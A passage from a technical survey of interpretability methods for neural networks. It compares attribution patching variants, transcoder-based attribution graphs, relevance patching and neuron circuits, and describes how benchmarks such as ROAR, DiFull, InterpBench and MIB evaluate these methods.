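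Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a baseline that uses the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17–26% lower in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons. It also had a lower error than the second-order corrections at the settings they tested on Gemma. However, Guided-AP and the baseline both found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons in Gemma. Guided-AP is better at estimating the many smaller effects, which matters little if the goal is only to find the most influential neurons.

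The sample must represent the neurons that will receive the correction. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of the nine settings and almost doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual prompts, it lowered the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75–79% in two Qwen models, without any patches on the new prompts. But on the indirect-object task, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the corrections were biased because the earlier measurements had favoured heads with large estimates on each prompt. They project that, where the method helps, it would make up the time spent patching earlier prompts after 500 to 2,700 new prompts.

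### Scores for groups of components

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for components that act together. GIM addresses what the paper calls attention self-repair. If two positions hold the same value and share nearly all of a head's attention, lowering one position's match score moves attention to the other. The head's output barely changes, so the gradient is close to zero, even though lowering both scores would move attention elsewhere and change the output.

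GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. It adjusts the softmax's temperature, which controls how evenly attention spreads; it holds the divisor in normalization layers constant; and it normalizes the gradients. The paper reports state-of-the-art results at finding circuits.

Zhang and Wang nevertheless found that GIM was worse than the plain estimate at predicting the effects of the strongest single heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. The example with two positions suggests why. Patching one match score alone has almost no effect, so the near-zero gradient is correct for a single patch. Raising both estimates helps a researcher include the pair in a circuit, but it exaggerates the effect of patching either one alone.

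The result also depends on which heads one counts. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that did not single out the strongest heads, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP* to 2.9%, and one second-order step to 1.0%.

*Matryoshka attribution* drops the attempt to estimate single patches and trains the scores to select good groups. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step has four parts:

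1. Draw a random number k, the size of the group to keep.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores giving higher values.
3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its value on the contrast prompt, in proportions set by the mask.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the mixture preserves the original answer better.

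Because k varies, a single ranking has to work for both small and large groups, and each smaller group is contained in the larger ones. Apart from a constant shift, the method's first gradient is the activation difference times the gradient at the mixed activations. After one simple update, the average over all values of k is a form of Integrated Gradients. Further training lets the scores depend on which other components are already in the group.

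The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the model's logit difference remains when circuits of different sizes replace the full model. A circuit that matched the model would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected circuits favour the right answer by a much larger logit difference than the full model does. The paper acknowledges that the measure has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits, and adds a second measure based on how often a circuit still favours the right answer.

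## Tracing circuits of neurons and learned features in language models

Patching and its approximations identify which components influence an output. To explain how the model produces that output, researchers also have to work out what each component does. This is difficult for many single neurons because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can infer from a high attribution score that such a neuron influenced the output, but not which of those things it was responding to.

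Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons, a and b, for three concepts: baseball, taxes and rivers. Rivers activate both neurons, so each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. We can still tell the concepts apart by computing three new numbers from the two activations:

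| Concept in the text | a | b | f1 = ReLU(a − b) | f2 = ReLU(b − a) | f3 = ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new number is active for only one concept, and the original activations are exact sums of these numbers, a = f1 + f3 and b = f2 + f3. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because a text about both baseball and taxes would also activate both neurons, and f3 would wrongly indicate rivers.

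### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns numbers like f1, f2 and f3 from data. Many researchers now use these learned features instead of neurons as the units of a circuit. Given a vector of activations x, the autoencoder computes its features as

f = g(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a ReLU or a similar function, and then multiplies f by a second matrix to rebuild x. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector while keeping most features at zero on any given input. There are usually far more features than coordinates in x. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have eight times as many.

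A sparse autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a layer of sparse features, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones:

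a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + D_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP block. E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off for large activations, so it depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

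The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them are active per token, and the normalised prediction error is 21.7%. They estimate that training a transcoder with five million features for the open model Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

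A cross-layer transcoder makes circuits shorter by letting each feature contribute to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to follow, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent the original model, which might build up the signal step by step.

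### The replacement model and its graph

Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features, built from an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy continuations, they had selected prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

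For a closer match on a particular prompt, a local replacement model fixes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, as CP-LRP does, and adds the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a constant. All its activations and outputs then equal the original's. This would be true even with a poor transcoder, because the constants make up any difference, so the exact match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

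An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produced one output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token vectors, the output logits and the errors. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so the graph cannot explain where its contribution came from. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge weight = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the slope of the target's summed input with respect to a_s. This slope covers every path that runs only through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Because these paths are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its summed input, apart from any bias. One backward pass from each target gives all the edges into it.

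The second version of the running example, y = h1 + h2 − n with n = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), has five edges if we treat its neurons as features. The output receives 1 from h1, 0.6 from h2 and −0.6 from n, while n receives 1 from h1 and 0.6 from h2. To measure a node's total influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply along every path:

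- The output's inputs become 0.455 from h1, 0.273 from h2 and 0.273 from n.
- The inputs to n become 0.625 from h1 and 0.375 from h2.
- The influence of h1 is 0.455 + 0.273 × 0.625 = 0.625.
- The influence of h2 is 0.273 + 0.273 × 0.375 = 0.375.

Taking absolute values makes paths with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling, so h2 has a positive influence even though removing only h2 leaves the output unchanged. In the first version of the network, the middle neuron m is inactive, so a graph of active features would omit it and show no path from h1 or h2 to the output.

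A full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They group related features by hand into "supernodes". Researchers can build such graphs for popular open-weights models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

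### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could first identify Texas and then find its capital, or it could use a shortcut, such as a memorised sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both the Texas features and the features promoting a capital lead to features that promote "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model performs both steps internally and also uses a shortcut.

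Since the graph describes the replacement model, they tested this account by intervening on the original. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measured the effects:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features.
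- Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

They also built a graph for the same question about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because replacing the state's features changed the answer to the new state's capital. Swapping in features for places that are not US states sometimes required activating them more strongly.

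Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Other aspects of the tests make agreement with the explanation more likely. The interventions fix the altered contributions over a range of layers, so effects on features within that range match the graph's direct effects by construction. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Inhibition also goes further than removal because it gives features negative values, which they never have on a real input. This could disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with the feature's usual role.

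Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs and interventions more systematically. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the frozen normalization makes the sizes of the effects differ so much. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for steps between nearby layers than for long chains.

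### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one cause of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945 but does not show how the model picked that option. Interventions showed that three features marking the correct answer were crucial to this choice.

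A match score in attention multiplies a query by a key, so explaining it requires assigning credit to pairs of features, one from each position. With 235 active features per token, two positions already give about 55,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues consider how to treat attention one of the most important directions for future work. Jantsch and colleagues' results support this, since their scores for internal components were best when most of the backward signal ran through queries, keys and gates.

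Errors can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter because something has suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead the model to say it cannot answer. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", including features active in either case. Such a comparison requires some idea of which contrast to test, and the graphs are meant to work without one.

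### Relevance patching

Circuits made of neurons don't have these error terms, because neuron activations are part of the original model. But there are so many neurons that researchers need a fast and accurate way to score them. Attribution patching is fast, but its gradients can be misleading in deep models. To address this, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with quantities from relevance propagation.

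Relevance propagation gives a component with activation h a relevance that we can write as

R = h · ρ

where the propagation coefficient ρ depends on the rules. Under the basic rule in a ReLU network, ρ is simply the gradient, as shown in the section on image classifiers. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, h′ − h, between the clean and contrast prompts. Relevance patching uses ρ instead:

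estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ρ

The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the method is as fast as attribution patching.

The coefficients differ from gradients at the non-linear steps. The smooth activation functions in most language models have the form f(x) = x·g(x). If relevance passes through this step unchanged, then x·ρ_x = f(x)·ρ_f, so ρ_x = g(x)·ρ_f. This means the backward pass treats g(x) as a constant. Normalization layers and gated neurons follow the rules from the section on transformers. The frozen-attention rule is optional, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in the experiments below.

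For one common function, SiLU, g is the logistic function. At x = 2, g(x) is 0.88, f(x) is 1.76 and the slope of f is 1.09. The two methods then estimate the fall in f as follows:

| Patch | True fall | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 2 to 0 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| x from 2 to 1 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

The relevance estimate is exact for a patch to zero because g(x) is the average slope between zero and x. For the smaller patch, the gradient is more accurate, so the rules do not guarantee a better estimate for every patch. They also do not help in the running example. A ReLU's coefficient equals its gradient, so h1 still scores 0 on the clean prompt.

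To test the method on real models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task and correlated the estimates with the results of activation patching:

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: relevance patching | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
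| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.956. For attention outputs, the gains were mostly smaller, largely because attribution patching was already accurate there, and the correlation fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, still had only moderate correlations.

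Some of the gain for MLP outputs may come from a few components. Attribution patching is particularly unreliable for the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which works almost like an extension of the token vectors, and one large error can greatly lower a correlation. The table also sums the scores over all the coordinates of each output, so it covers whole layers at each position and does not test whether the method is accurate for single neurons.

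### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

Researchers use scores for single neurons to choose a circuit, and then test the circuit as a whole. Let m(C) be the average of a metric, such as the logit difference, when only the components in circuit C keep their own activations and mean ablation replaces all the others. Let m(M) be the metric for the full model, m(∅) the metric with every component ablated, and C̄ the set of components outside the circuit. Arora and colleagues use two measures:

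faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own, so it should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, so, despite its name, it should be close to 0. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.4, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

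The running example shows why both measures are necessary. With zero ablation, y is 1 for the full network and 0 with both neurons removed. A circuit containing only h1 still gives y = 1, so its faithfulness is 1. But removing that circuit leaves h2, which alone gives y = 0.6, so completeness is 0.6 and most of the output survives without the circuit.

### Circuits of single neurons

Arora and colleagues challenge the belief that circuits of neurons must be much larger than circuits of learned features. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored components on 300 pairs of openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

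Arora and colleagues first changed the definition of a neuron. Earlier comparisons with learned features had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output. They instead used the activations before the block's final projection, which is also the definition used here. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller when Integrated Gradients was the scoring method. The reduction was similar in two Gemma 2 models.

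The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of learned features. Switching from Integrated Gradients to relevance patching closed the gap. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions twice, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position. The circuit consists only of MLP neurons, so it does not explain how attention heads carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

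Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, also studying subject-verb agreement, obtained a very different result for the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 learned features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. They followed the setup of one of the earlier studies that Arora and colleagues criticise for taking neurons after the projection. This could explain much of the difference, though the models also differ greatly in size.

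A circuit also includes edges, the connections between its neurons. To find them, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and scored up to half a million connections between them. An edge's score is the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron, multiplied by the target's own score. They had to block gradients through the MLP blocks in between so that each edge measured only a direct effect, because the circuits were less faithful otherwise. Even the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far too many to inspect by hand, even if the circuit has few neurons.

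*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a much smaller circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns.
- The attention head carries this signal to the position where the model predicts the verb.
- Eight neurons there raise or lower the preference for the matching verb form.

Mean-ablating this circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing its activations with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa, produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%.

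The researchers chose the head and some of the neurons by hand and removed three redundant neurons, so the result does not show that an automatic method would find such a small circuit. They acknowledge that a second head carries some of the signal. The model had mastered agreement within 2% of its training steps, using a more diffuse set of neurons. With further training, that set shrank while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

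### Dallas and Austin in single neurons

To test whether neurons could also reveal steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues repeated the study of state capitals on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 50 questions. For each question, they kept every neuron whose relevance was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. They interpreted the results with the help of descriptions that a language model had written for each neuron.

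For the question about Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | none given |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "is" when referring to state capitals |
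| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, also affected the answers to other questions. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the step from a state to its capital.

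The six groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew the categories from the study of Claude and chose fewer than a tenth of the high-scoring neurons to fill them. They also used this example to choose the steering factor for each group. The experiment shows that neurons with these roles exist and affect the answer, but it doesn't show what the other 234 neurons contribute.

### Choosing between neurons and learned features

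Ameisen and colleagues compared their learned features with neurons, but they set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Raising this threshold made the remaining neurons easier to interpret, until they roughly matched the features on automated measures. However, no threshold gave as good a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as the features did. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison does not test the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of features. The objection seems fair, because a neuron with a low activation can still be important. Still, the comparison suggests that weakly active neurons are harder to interpret.

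The neurons in a faithful circuit of 200 neurons can still be hard to interpret. The tests use a narrow set of sentences, so a polysemantic neuron may appear to have a single role because its other meanings never come up. Its description could then be wrong for other text, and intervening on it could have unexpected effects there.

Learned features have similar but milder problems. One feature in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy". Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse. The researchers therefore had to group features by hand, much as Arora and colleagues grouped neurons.

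The main disadvantage of learned features is that they reconstruct a model's activations with some error. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream from their feature circuits in Pythia-70M, performance collapsed. The circuits' faithfulness therefore depended partly on information that no feature captured. Neuron circuits have no such error, and researchers can test them by overwriting activations in the original model, without training a new set of features for every model or stage of training.

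Relevance patching and learned masks such as *Matryoshka attribution* can score both neurons and learned features, so the choice of unit does not restrict the choice of scoring method much. Starting with neurons therefore seems sensible, especially for a narrow behaviour with a measurable output. Ameisen and colleagues accept that neurons can give useful results in their own pipeline. Learned features are worth the extra training when the high-scoring neurons have no coherent descriptions, provided that researchers report how much of the result depends on error terms. With either unit, a second circuit might do equally well (see the section on unique mechanisms).

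## How the methods are tested

The correct attribution scores for a trained network are unknown. The randomised-weight checks described earlier don't need them, because they test only whether a method's scores depend on what the network has learned. A stricter test needs a standard of correctness, and the ranking of the methods depends on which standard is used.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

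A deletion test takes a method's ranking of pixels, tokens or neurons and checks how quickly the output falls when they are removed in that order:

1. Set the highest-ranked part to its reference value, run the network and record the output.
2. Set the next part to its reference value as well, and continue until none are left.
3. Plot the output against the fraction deleted and calculate the area under the curve.

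A deletion test removes parts in ranked order, starting with the most relevant, and measures the area under the curve of the network's output. A good ranking lowers the output early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with everything deleted and restores the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better. Most tests of relevance scores in transformers were deletion or insertion tests.

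The running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6, has only two possible rankings:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 first | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| h2 first | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.55 |

Ranking h1 first gives a better result on both the deletion and insertion tests. Zero ablation (0.4 and 0), the Shapley value (0.7 and 0.3) and Integrated Gradients (0.625 and 0.375) all rank h1 first, so they do equally well. Deletion and insertion curves test only the order of the scores, so a method can do well even if the sizes of its scores are wrong.

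Pixel-removal tests use the trained network's output as the standard, so they are easy to run on any model. But a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) add that a "removed" patch can still influence the network through its shape and location.

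Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2018 to deal with unnatural inputs. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test photograph with a constant colour, trained a new network on the altered photographs, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such photographs, a loss of accuracy should come from missing evidence. On ImageNet, accuracy was still about 63% after they removed 90% of the pixels at random, compared with about 77% on intact photographs. Removing pixels in the order given by gradients, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing them at random. Some methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did clearly better.

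ROAR retrains the network after deleting the highest-ranked pixels, so it tests a different network from the one the scores were meant to explain. Suppose two pixels are always equal and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first pixel highest. After that pixel is removed, a retrained network can use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR rates the correct ranking poorly. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the label, for example by tracing the object's outline. ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information about the label than which pixels a particular network used.

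### Images with the evidence in a known place

Researchers can also test a method without removing anything, by building an image in which the location of the evidence is known. In the grid pointing game, they arrange four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and use the method to explain the network's score for one of the classes. The result is the share of positive attribution that falls on the matching photograph. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

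The standard is not fully reliable because the network processes the whole grid. If two photographs show different dog breeds, features of one may really raise the score for the other. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues created DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and bases each class score on only one photograph. Any attribution to the other photographs is certainly wrong. They also placed a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner to detect methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

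They tested each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet152, with 2,000 attributions per method for each kind of grid. The comparison includes Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of a layer by their average gradients and adds them up. The main results were:

| Method | Grid game, at the pixels | Grid game, at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
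|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | poor | poor | near-perfect |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | poor | good | near-perfect |
| LRP, with the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers | good | good | near-perfect |
| Occlusion | mixed | good | good |
| Grad-CAM | very poor | good | highlights both copies of the class |

Researchers tend to apply Grad-CAM at the last layer but gradient methods at the pixels, where the task is much harder, so the usual comparison is unfair to the gradient methods. When applied at the same layer, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM performed about equally well.

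LRP's strong result depended on its settings. It localised well at every depth with the positive-only rule or with the gamma rule at γ = 0.25, but poorly at the pixels when γ was 0.01 or less. Rao and colleagues suspect that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs assigned at the last layer, so the pixel map keeps that layer's good localisation. This would also reconcile the result with the failure of similar rules in the randomisation tests, where the fine detail of the maps hardly depended on the upper layers. A grid test cannot detect this insensitivity because it measures only the total attribution in each region.

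Blurring shows the same limitation. After Rao and colleagues smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps for VGG19 with a wide filter, these pixel-level maps localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring cancels positive and negative noise within a photograph, but it also removes fine detail, which the test does not measure.

DiFull can therefore prove that a method is wrong, but not that it is right. Gradient methods are guaranteed a good result, even if their scores within the correct photograph are poor, because the gradient from a disconnected photograph is zero. LRP has no such guarantee. Rao and colleagues show that one can rewrite a network, without changing its function, so that LRP gives high relevance to pixels that have no influence on the output.

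### Transformers with a known circuit

The equivalent for language models is a transformer whose circuit is known because researchers built it. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that counts how often each token occurs, into the weights of a transformer. Tracr assigns the program's variables to coordinates of the residual stream and its steps to attention heads and MLP blocks, so the correct circuit follows from the program. The weights are not trained, and they differ greatly from those of a trained model because most are zero and each variable has its own coordinates.

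InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Training combines three goals:

- The model should give the right answers.
- Patching a circuit component from another input should have the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the reference program.
- Patching a component outside the circuit should not change the output.

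In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind for the indirect-object task and checked how well each method ranked its edges. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random edge in the circuit outranks a random edge outside it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scored 0.73. Its variant with averaged gradients, EAP-IG, scored 0.71 when they blended the two prompts' token vectors and 0.81 when they blended the activations at each layer. Actually patching every edge scored only 0.28.

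Exact patching's score of 0.28 is puzzling. Random scores gave 0.44 where 0.5 was expected, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little, but 0.28 is well below both figures. At that score, exact patching usually ranked edges outside the circuit above those inside it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for this slow method, and that an edge's effect on its own may not predict its effect in combination with others. Neither point obviously explains a ranking so much worse than chance, and one trained model is too little evidence to conclude that exact patching is bad at finding circuits.

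Trained models like these have more ordinary weights than Tracr's, but they are still unusual because their training penalises any influence from outside the circuit. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has backup heads that take over when others are missing. A method that recovers the planted circuit may therefore still fail on a model with several overlapping circuits. Researchers can also use planted circuits to test explanations of what the components do, as well as methods for locating them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can give such explanations, a problem it describes as widely understudied.

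### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses ordinary language models, for which nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues chose GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks:

- the indirect-object task
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box
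- school science questions from the ARC dataset, in an easy and a challenging set

Every prompt comes with a fixed contrast prompt. A method scores the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, and the highest-scoring ones form circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of all edges to the whole model. For each circuit, the benchmark gives every edge outside it the value from the contrast prompt and calculates faithfulness by the formula in the previous section. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, the two scores are

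CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when every circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. If faithfulness were 2 at every circuit size, CPR would be 2, twice that of a perfect copy, but CMD would be 1, which is worse than a random selection of edges. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that support a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole computation, including the components that work against the answer.

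Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of k. Circuits with more than half the edges therefore account for half the score, and those with less than a tenth account for only a tenth, which is odd because researchers in this field look for small circuits.

The next table shows these scores alongside the results for the planted circuit. The CPR figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). All the methods in the table use reference values from the contrast prompt.

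| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC | GPT-2, indirect object: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen2.5, indirect object: CMD | Qwen2.5: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 by both scores but last on the planted circuit. On Qwen2.5, its CMD was much closer to the 0.72 of random edges than to EAP-IG's. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all the tasks, followed closely by the other gradient methods and a learned mask.

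The reference values also affect the ranking. EAP with average activations did slightly better than EAP with contrast prompts on the planted circuit, at 0.78, but much worse on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.29. The evaluation uses contrast prompts, which favours circuits found with the same prompts. When the benchmark measures a circuit's size, it counts each included component as all its outgoing edges, so methods that score whole components can hardly compete. Attribution patching on components had a CMD of 0.38 on GPT-2, but this does not show that its scores for those components were poor.

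A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a specific concept, such as the carried digit in addition. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the ordinary coordinates of the model's vectors.

### The 2025 shared task and later methods

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results in a shared task. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and Arad and colleagues evaluated them on prompts the teams had not seen.

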